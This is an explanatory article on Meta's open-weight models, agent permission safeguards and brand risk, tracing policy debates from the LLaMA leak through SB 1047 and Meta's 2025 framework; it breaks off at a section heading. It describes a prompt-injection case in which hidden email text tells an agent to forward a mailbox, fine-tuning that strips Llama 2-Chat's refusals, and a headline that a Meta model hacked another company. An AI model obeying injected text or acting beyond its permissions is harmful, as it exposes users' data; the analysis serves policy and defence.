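# Open-weight models, permissive AI agents and brand risk: the case of Meta

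## What open weights, permissive agents and brand risk are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Both give people outside the developer considerable power, and people have argued for years over how much harm follows. They also disagree about whether a well-known company takes more care because it has a reputation to lose. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been central to these debates.

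In 2026 Meta's handling of its own AI seemed to conflict with its public argument for sharing the technology widely. On 10 August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) for breaking into computers, almost nothing would be secure, but if everyone had one, everyone's systems would get hardened. He says the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A month later Meta launched a consumer agent called Muse with tight restrictions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing the agent does reaches the internet unless a separate program, Sentinel, approves it. In October Meta offered its strongest models, described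 in its *Muse Wonder* (2026), only through its own products and programming interface. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, a split described in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

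Part of the contradiction is only verbal. Zuckerberg promised everyone *access* to superintelligence and "some open source models", but his essay never commits Meta to publishing every set of weights. People can use a model through Meta's app without Meta releasing its weights. But the difference between access and open weights matters to Zuckerberg's argument. In one of the essay's examples, everybody has a superintelligent lawyer. If all those lawyers run on Meta's servers, Meta can switch them off, so they make a poor check on Meta.

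### Weights, hosting and licences

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, after which they are stored as a file. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the October model 816 billion parameters (here, the weights), with 42 billion active at a time. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta demonstrated the model on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Someone with two such computers can run it with no Meta account and no internet connection once the download has finished.

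A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests, and the provider runs the model and returns the answers. This lets the provider log requests, filter answers, suspend accounts or quickly replace a faulty model for all users. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, publishing the weights lets people download, inspect and modify a model they could otherwise reach only through the company's products or interface.

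Whether a provider can monitor use does not depend only on whether a model's weights are open. Muse Spark Open also runs on the servers of Together AI, Groq and other hosting firms, which can monitor their own customers but cannot stop a customer they have turned away from downloading the model. A provider can also choose to give up some of its ability to monitor. Meta announced in September that it would add a version of Muse that encrypts the user's whole workspace with a key only the user holds, so that Meta cannot see the contents.

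Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists support for the two usual kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model worked examples and adjusts the weights to make it more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A hospital might use either method to teach a model its own record-keeping. The same methods can weaken a model's refusals, because the tendency to refuse is also encoded in the weights. Companies that host models sometimes sell fine-tuning too, but they can check the training data first.

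People often call open-weight models "open source", and Zuckerberg's essay does so throughout. For ordinary software, the term means that the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. Open-weight models can fall short of this in two ways: the developer may withhold some of what went into the model, or the licence may restrict its use. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* explains that people who download Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August, can alter it but do not get everything that went into making it. Glimmer does have a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

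Muse Spark Open falls short on the licence too. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", and a company that deploys it needs a separate agreement with Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Every user must accept a list of permitted uses. All these terms also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. Lambert thinks many users will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only the worst offenders. Such a licence gives Meta grounds to sue an identifiable business that breaks the terms, but does very little to stop an anonymous criminal.

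The label has legal weight in Europe. Kitson notes that Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act spares genuinely open-source models some of the paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk", in which case the full requirements apply whatever the licence. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that the most advanced models therefore mostly fall outside the exemption. It is also doubtful that a licence with a revenue limit and a list of permitted uses counts as genuinely open source.

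### How an agent reads mail and edits files

Suppose someone asks an agent to find last month's invoices in their email and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. A language model cannot do this alone because it only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions. It sends the model the request and a list of tools for searching mail, opening messages, reading files, writing to files and sending messages. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names one tool and fills in the details, such as a mail search for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then produces another call to open the first message. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

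The harness carries out every action, and the model never accesses the mailbox itself, so the harness is a natural place to set limits. For each kind of call, a permission setting determines whether the harness runs it, blocks it, or stops to ask the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel sorts Muse's proposed actions this way, and users can allow reading without allowing writing, or grant a permission for one task or a limited time.

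Course slides from UT Austin on agents that write code suggest a rule for when an agent should ask the user first. The agent can freely read files inside the project folder, and it can edit them because the user can see and undo each change. It needs approval to install outside software or publish code. The general principle is that "outward, irreversible actions always ask". In the invoice example, the agent could open messages and fill in the spreadsheet unattended, but would have to ask before sending or permanently deleting anything. A permissive agent is one that by default reads, writes, runs or sends a great deal without asking. Many people met this style of agent early in 2026 through a harness called OpenClaw.

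Asking for approval more often does not always make an agent safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex, and then they approve the one important request along with the rest. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets low-risk ones proceed where the user has already authorised them.

The invoice task also illustrates prompt injection. One of the messages could contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an unfamiliar address. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which to obey. The programmer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on *applications* built on language models. The word fits, because the same deceived model can do very different damage in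 different harnesses. If the harness only lets it read mail and write to one spreadsheet, the user ends up with a wrong spreadsheet. If it can send mail without asking, the attacker gets the user's correspondence, and a backup can't undo the leak. Better training has not solved the problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model underneath Meta's assistant, like many of its peers, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent.

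### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights through training. Meta says it filters Muse Spark's training data and then trains the model for safety, which includes teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards work in the system around the weights. Meta monitors live traffic with automated tools, and a provider can also screen requests, ban accounts or put a program like Sentinel between an agent and the internet.

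When a developer publishes a model's weights, the release includes the safeguards trained into the model but not the ones that run around it. In the model card for Muse Spark Open, quoted by Lambert, Meta says it gave this version extra safety training so that it would better resist misuse when run without "system guardrails", and recommends that anyone who deploys it add their own. A bank will probably do so, but a fraudster will not, and can also try to remove the extra training by fine-tuning the model. Researchers can measure how much it costs to remove the training this way.

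Refusal training and permission settings also address different dangers, though both are called safety. Refusals protect other people from the user, while permissions mostly protect the user from the agent's mistakes and from strangers who hijack it. An approval request doesn't stop a fraudster, who will approve it. Refusal training does little to protect the owner of the mailbox, because a request to forward an email looks harmless.

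### Who holds the model, and what the agent may do

So a company that builds agents makes two decisions that public argument tends to run together under the word "open". One is who may hold the model. The other is what the agent may do without asking. Either answer to one can go with either answer to the other:

| Combination | Who can monitor use | Who can repair a fault | Who can withdraw it | Who is likely to get the blame |
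|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, agent that asks (Meta's Muse) | The provider, unless it has encrypted itself out | The provider, for all users at once | The provider | The provider |
| Hosted model, permissive agent (OpenClaw linked to a hosted model) | The provider sees what passes through the model; the user sees the rest | The provider for the model, the harness's maker for the harness | The provider can cut off the model; the harness stays with the user | Provider, harness maker and user, in dispute |
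| Open-weight model, agent that asks (Muse Glimmer with approvals switched on) | Whoever runs it | Anyone who runs it; the developer can only offer a new version | Nobody, once copies exist | Whoever runs it, and the developer by name |
| Open-weight model, permissive agent (the same model with approvals off) | Whoever runs it, if they are looking | As above, perhaps after the damage | Nobody, once copies exist | Whoever runs it, if anyone can find them; otherwise the developer |

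A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot take back released weights, so a mistake in a release is permanent. This is the strongest reason for caution about releasing weights. However, open weights let users make repairs themselves. A hospital that finds a fault in a downloaded model can fix it the same day, while a customer of a hosted model has to wait for the provider.

Switching from an agent that asks for approval to a permissive one also shortens the time between an error and its consequences. With approvals on, a person has at least a chance to stop the agent from forwarding the mailbox. Approvals are a weaker safeguard in the third row than in the first. Meta presents Glimmer as a model for agents that draft replies and organise files on the user's own machine, and whoever controls that machine can usually turn approvals off. With Muse, Meta controls enforcement, and the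 user chooses among the settings Meta provides.

### Brand risk and the three questions

Brand risk is the loss of trust, customers or political goodwill that a company expects if people blame its product for harm. It depends on how likely the harm is, how likely the public is to trace it to the company, and how much the company would then lose. The public can make that link quickly and attach it to a person. When Chan and Ortutay (2026) covered Zuckerberg's August essay in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, the headline continued "days after his model hacked another company". Zuckerberg grants in the essay that people will not adopt agents they do not trust with sensitive matters, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the product as a bet on that trust. Meta is poorly placed to win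 it. Fast Company Middle East suggests that trust may be the biggest barrier to the agent's success, and Techlicious recalls that the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. One could argue from this record that Meta has little reputation left to protect, or that it has more to prove than its rivals and will take more care.

The dispute over Meta comes down to three questions. The first is whether openness adds harm, since a criminal who cannot get Meta's weights may find another model, or a search engine, that works as well. Researchers call the extra harm marginal risk. A developer's own safety report more often estimates residual risk, the danger that remains once its safeguards are in place. A model can score badly on one measure and well on the other.

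The useful way to test whether permissive agents add harm is to compare the same model in a loose harness and in a strict one, allowing for users who approve everything anyway.

The hardest question to settle is whether fear for the brand restrains companies from releasing open weights or permissive agents. A company that withholds a model or adds an approval step may be thinking of regulators, competitors or the harm itself, and will usually call its reason "safety" in any case. The best evidence would be a case in which the danger stayed the same and only the chance of blame changed.

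## 2023 and 2024: From the LLaMA leak to the argument about marginal risk

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers, whose applications it judged case by case. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the weights leaked a week later and that anyone could then find them online. They expected more such leaks, because a model's weights usually fill less than 256 gigabytes and people can pass on a file of that size without leaving a trace.

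Even the limited release was risky. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* describes a company that felt left behind while OpenAI's ChatGPT got all the attention. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist Meta had hired to lead its AI research, proposed sharing the model. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use it and that regulators would take an interest. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, only three months after public criticism led Meta to take down Galactica, its model for scientific writing.

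The lawyers were right about the politics. That summer US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta demanding answers. In the passage Nover quotes, they accused the company of having in effect "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors" with little forethought. They were blaming Meta for the spread of a model it had tried to restrict.

Meta loosened access after the leak, though a company driven by fear of blame might have tightened it. In July 2023 it published Llama 2, in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Meta later said it had planned to release a model to researchers first, learn from their feedback and then move to a commercial licence. That account omits the leak, which probably made the decision easier, since the application process had failed within a week and was of little use.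 Meta also had commercial reasons. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it gave up little by not charging for a model. David Evan Harris, who once managed research on responsible AI at Meta, told Nover that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta", because outsiders find ways to make the model better and cheaper to run.

Outsiders also gained a great deal. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. Everyone had to accept a list of prohibited uses, which Harris thought only the threat of a lawsuit could enforce. Meta also published a guide for developers who built on the model. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) describes the guide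 as sensible but frustratingly unspecific, and observes that Meta was placing enormous trust in those developers.

### Removing the refusals for less than $200

Meta had invested heavily in training the conversational version, Llama 2-Chat, to refuse harmful requests. Within months, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a determined user could remove most of that training. They fine-tuned all three sizes of the model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. They then tested the original and fine-tuned versions of the largest model on 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking. The original refused 744 (95 per cent), while the fine-tuned version refused five.

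The change did not make the model less able. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This matters because a developer might have hoped that removing the refusals would also damage the rest of the model.

The experiment measured whether the model would answer, not whether its answers would help a criminal. An altered copy may comply with a request for an attack plan and produce a useless one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time offered limited scope for misuse, and they withheld their altered weights and training data. Even without fine-tuning, the original Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35 to 55 per cent of a second set of requests when the wording included a simple trick. Fine-tuning therefore removed a safeguard that was already weak.

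The weakness also affected hosted models. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, who degraded the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model through the company's paid fine-tuning service and found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI could close that service, but Meta could do nothing about a copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer. Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety testing in detail without discussing deliberate fine-tuning of this kind. They urge developers to test for it before releasing weights, as some began to do in 2025.

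### Meta's case for openness

In March 2024 Meta set out its position on open weights in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing advice on the subject for President Biden. Zuckerberg followed in July with a public letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", released alongside Llama 3.1. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was the most powerful open-weight model released up to that point.

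Much of Meta's argument in the filing is that thousands of outsiders will find flaws that a company's own staff miss. It gives the example of BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot that researchers found they could trick into remembering false information. Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. The example is a good one, but the scrutiny improved the next model rather than the one already released. The filing concedes that a developer can't patch an open model as it would ordinary software, so any copies of the flawed version keep their flaw.

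Meta also argues that open models help defence by giving capable tools to many more people who protect computer systems, and that those people can run the models on confidential material without sending it to anyone. Closed models, according to Meta, "create an illusion of security", because somebody may steal or leak the weights. Meta argues that only the developer would then know enough about the model to limit the damage, whereas outsiders would already have spent months examining an open model. Meta had experienced such a leak with LLaMA. But the risk of theft is at least as strong a reason to guard the weights better as it is to publish them.

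Zuckerberg put more stress on competition and control. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes him as writing that openness will ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". The filing adds the economic argument that a free model sets a floor, which prevents any company from charging excessive prices for the basic technology. Zuckerberg was also candid about the benefit to Meta, which had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters suspected Meta of favouring openness because it had come late to the field and wanted to open it up. Even if they were right, the arguments about scrutiny and competition could still be sound, but Meta would have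 less reason to give its models away once it had caught up.

In January 2024 Zuckerberg had said that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Meta committed itself less firmly in its filing to NTIA. It said that it was "not dogmatic", that it decided case by case whether to release a model, and that it had already kept some back. It had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, which generates speech and might be used to impersonate people, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta also noted that training might soon cost more than $1 billion, in which case publishing a model might not make business sense.

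### The case against releases that nobody can undo

Seger and colleagues had made the opposing case the previous autumn, and it was narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and that existing models probably could not enable the most extreme damage. They claimed that some highly capable models, likely to appear soon, would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

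They gave three reasons: such models could help people cause extreme harm, publishing them would probably help attackers more than defenders, and developers could pursue the aims of openness in less risky ways. Any harm would be worse because a release cannot be undone. The developer can offer a safer version later, but the people most likely to cause harm will ignore it. Seger and colleagues add that even well-meaning users may turn the safer version down. A patch for ordinary software usually improves the program, but a safety patch for a model often removes an ability, and people who liked that ability will keep the old copy.

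Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, but Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for models. They drew on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked what decides which side benefits more from publication. Much depends on whether attackers could get the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can find a fix and get everyone to install it. Attackers often find a flaw in a web browser unaided, but a programmer can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to millions of machines. Language models are harder to fix because nobody may know which of their billions of weights cause the bad behaviour, a repair may work only some of the time, and downloaded copies do not update automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing the most capable models would favour attackers.

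Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger and colleagues take this as evidence that one company's release can expose weaknesses in other companies' models. A supporter of openness would reply that without open weights, the weakness would have stayed hidden until somebody less scrupulous found it.

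Seger and colleagues wanted developers to provide some access to their models. They proposed giving auditors and researchers special access and releasing models in stages, with time to watch how people used each version before a stronger one came out. They acknowledged that, during the wait, rivals may take the market and people who could have used the model go without it. Auditors would also depend on the company's continuing goodwill for access, which they would not need if they could download the model.

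### Marginal risk in six steps

By early 2024, critics of open models could point to altered versions that would answer almost anything, and defenders could reply that a search engine would too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a common method for settling such disputes. An analyst judges an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing technology or closed models, and works through six steps for each kind of misuse. The paper tried the method on two examples, using AI to find security flaws in software and creating sexual images of real people without their consent. Its 25 authors included Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, and Meta's filing cited the method a month later.

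1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would work, and who would attempt it with what resources, since a lone hacker and a government behave differently.

2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models. Attackers already had free tools that search software for flaws. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such pictures of women.

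3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in several layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. Social media platforms can take down images, though the software that makes them runs on ordinary computers.

4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. For sexual images there was plenty of evidence. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and anyone could then use the result without skill. Real victims had come forward.

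5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. It is much harder to stop people from making images with a model that runs on a phone or laptop, so the authors suggest acting against the specially altered models and against distribution.

6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The analysis of software flaws assumes that defenders will invest in the new tools and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift much as models improve.

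Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The contrast supports their method, because a single verdict on "open models" would have been wrong about one of these risks. The finding on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and holds only as long as its assumptions do.

The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For instance, an experiment on biological weapons had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but had not established how much of that information was already on the internet. The paper noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily mistaken. But such a study can't show whether open models have made things worse.

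The framework has limits, several of which its authors list. It can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It leaves out the benefits of a release, so a developer can't decide whether to publish from marginal risk alone, however precise the estimate. The authors set aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which they considered too speculative. The result can also depend on the choice of what to compare the release with.

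### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Imagine a country where criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to trick people by email, using tools they already have. Mail filters and banks stop 90 per cent of the attempts. The other 10,000 succeed and cost their victims $1,000 each, or $10 million in total.

Now suppose a company publishes a model that writes convincing messages, and the number of attempts rises to 150,000. If defences stay as they were, 15,000 succeed and victims lose $15 million. The marginal harm is the loss with the release minus the $10 million loss without it, or $5 million. But mail providers can also download the model. If they use it to improve their filters so that 92 per cent of attempts are stopped, 12,000 succeed, victims lose $12 million, and the marginal harm falls to $2 million.

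That subtraction counts the better filters as an effect of the release. If the mail providers would have improved them anyway, the estimate of losses without the release should include the better filters too. In that case, 92 per cent filters would have cut the loss from 100,000 attempts to $8 million, so the release added $4 million. Arguments about whether open models help defenders often depend on whether defences would have improved anyway, which is easy to overlook because the actual losses are the same in both cases.

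If a rival had already published a model nearly as good, criminals would be making 140,000 attempts a year with it against the improved filters, and victims would be losing $11.2 million. The company's own release would raise those losses to $12 million, so its marginal harm would be only $0.8 million. The table shows the four results.

| Invented case | Yearly loss with the release | Yearly loss without it | Marginal harm |
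|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stay the same | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| The release leads to better filters | $12 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Filters would have improved anyway | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| A rival's similar model is already available | $12 million | $11.2 million | $0.8 million |

So a model can become more acceptable to release without becoming any safer, simply because the best model already available has improved. This is partly reasonable, because if criminals already have an equivalent, withholding one more model protects hardly anybody and denies it to everyone else. But it matters a lot whether the existing model is open or hosted, because the owner of a hosted model can close criminals' accounts. If that happened with the rival's model in the example, the loss without the release would drop back to $8 million and the marginal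 harm would rise to $4 million, but by then nobody could withdraw the published weights.

A more serious objection is that small increments of harm add up. If a rule permitted any release that added less than $1 million a year in losses, ten developers could publish models one after another, each adding $0.8 million. Every release would comply and do little harm alone, but together they would add $8 million a year. Each developer could also truthfully say that its own model makes little difference because the others are available.

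The best reply is that a developer deciding alone can only control how much its own release adds. If the other nine will publish regardless, holding back saves at most $0.8 million a year. A government can set a rule for all ten, so it should also measure the total against a fixed starting point. Developers might do the same if they expect rivals to follow their example.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because others may fine-tune the model later, and it recommends repeating the evaluation when circumstances change.

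### What NTIA recommended

NTIA invited public comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses. In July it published its advice to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency adopted a demanding standard of marginal risk, under which a risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

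NTIA saw the danger in that last comparison and cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model. This partly addresses the objection about increments, although NTIA did not say how much total risk would justify action.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It also observed that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon. It thought future models might pose more risk, particularly if developers trained them on specialised or confidential data.

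The evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. NTIA noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal login details, but also that hackers had plenty of free tools and might not bother to replace them. It thought the most significant near-term increase in risk might be in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Meta had used phishing to argue the opposite in its filing. It reasoned that criminals had sent such emails for years without language models, that the harm occurs only when someone falls for one, and that better authentication would protect people however the attacker wrote the message. These points are true, but they don't show that the marginal risk is zero. In the invented example, criminals also had working tools before the release, and the extra 50,000 attempts caused the damage.

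NTIA concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In its summary, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to keep the option. It recommended that officials meanwhile gather evidence, watch for warning signs and prepare to act. NTIA wanted them to track, among other things, the delay between a new ability's appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one, since that delay is the time available to prepare.

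The agency acknowledged a weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release. Because a government can't reverse the release of open weights, waiting for evidence works only if someone is testing closed models for these dangers and the tests give enough warning. The executive order that commissioned NTIA's work also limited it to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, though NTIA acknowledged that smaller models were catching up with larger ones.

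### The dispute over SB 1047

By then, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have regulated large models without waiting. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The version passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), required a developer to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

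No Llama model of the time would have qualified. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, less than half the threshold. But its next generation might well have exceeded it, and Understanding AI explains why Meta's lawyers would have worried. The bill would also have made developers answer for derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. The experiments on Llama 2 had already shown that a stranger could remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. If Meta had to answer for all such copies, its only safe choice might have been to publish no weights.

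Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that did not yet exist. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open development, made a similar objection. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for everyday crime but weaker for the disasters the bill was about, because a developer can test in advance whether an altered copy of its model gives substantial help with a weapon, while a word processor gives no such help. Some of the bill's supporters accepted that it might stop certain releases and thought it should. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter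 on AI, argued that any company the law stopped from releasing a model ought to be stopped.

Wiener made concessions over the summer. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), he said that developers would have to shut down only models still in their possession, and would not be responsible once someone had turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. Under the final text, a fine-tuned model counted as different only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This did little for Meta, because the copies of Llama 2 that refused almost nothing had cost less than $200 each to make, and copies like those would still have counted as derivatives of the original.

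The California bill contained its own version of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other models large enough for the law to cover did not count as "elsewhere". A developer could therefore have cited a textbook or a website in its defence, but not a rival's covered model, even an equally dangerous one. This would have limited the problem of increments, whether or not the drafters had it in mind.

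Opponents of SB 1047 used NTIA's advice against restricting open weights to argue against the bill. In August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, cited the agency's finding in a letter to Wiener. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, as Meta had just withheld advanced models from Europe. NTIA's work supported the opponents' view of the bill's likely effect, but the agency had also suggested that the government encourage audits and, where appropriate, require them. That supported part of Wiener's approach, since SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026.

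Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions open models, although many people on both sides had treated the bill as a decision about them. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost. It would have imposed strict standards on a large model that did something trivial, but none on a small, specialised model that might be just as dangerous. A law based on that reasoning could have covered more open development than SB 1047 would have, since small models are the easiest to download and run.

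## 2025: Testing open weights for the worst misuse

Before 2025, developers who published a model's weights usually reported how often it refused dangerous requests, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the model as released, which an attacker can modify. The experiments on Llama 2 had already shown that anyone could remove the refusals for less than $200. Once the refusals are gone, the danger depends on what the model knows and can do, and on how much an attacker can add to that.

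In February 2025, Meta published a policy for judging models by the disasters they might make possible. In August, before releasing its own open-weight model, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it.

### Meta's three levels of risk

Meta called its policy the Frontier AI Framework. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but noted that the company had already promised at an international AI summit in Seoul to set such limits.

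Under the framework, Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent. Its staff work out how an attacker might cause each one, then estimate how much a given model would help. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces part of Meta's list of these disasters. It includes known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spreading to people with little or moderate skill, and highly skilled people developing biological weapons with new capabilities.

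Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels. It can release a moderate-risk model. A high-risk model would help significantly with one of the disasters. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, Meta would limit access to such a model inside the company and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. Techzine reports that Meta would stop work on such a model until it could make the model less dangerous, and would meanwhile take unspecified measures to keep it from becoming public.

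Openness counted in a model's favour in two ways. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that introduced the framework, Meta said it would consider the benefits of its technology as well as the catastrophic risks. It also said that publishing models helped it anticipate risks, because it could learn from outsiders' independent assessments. Meta even wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. But as with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2, outsiders' findings could improve only the next model.

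The word "uniquely" also made the top level very hard to reach. If two companies each had a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon, neither model would uniquely enable the attack. This is marginal risk in an extreme form, since the existence of one dangerous model could keep the next one out of the critical category. The second model could still count as high-risk, so Meta would have to reduce the danger before release, but the framework was vague about how. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum found the safeguards unpromising where Meta described them at all. That was a serious gap for a company that published weights, because a safeguard that downloaders can easily remove does not bring a high risk down to moderate. The Center for AI Policy also criticised Meta for considering only misuse by people and leaving out the dangers of agents. (Meta wrote a new framework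 in 2026.)

By the summer Zuckerberg was sounding more cautious. In a short manifesto on "personal superintelligence", published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) compared the manifesto with his 2024 letter, which had called openness necessary for a good future with AI. He had already said in a 2024 podcast interview that openness might stop being safe if AI's abilities changed significantly. The manifesto did not name a model, a test or a threshold, so readers could not tell from it what Meta would withhold. Nolan also noted that companies have a commercial reason to keep a powerful model private, because rivals can copy an open one, though Zuckerberg had said the year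 before that this did not apply to Meta.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

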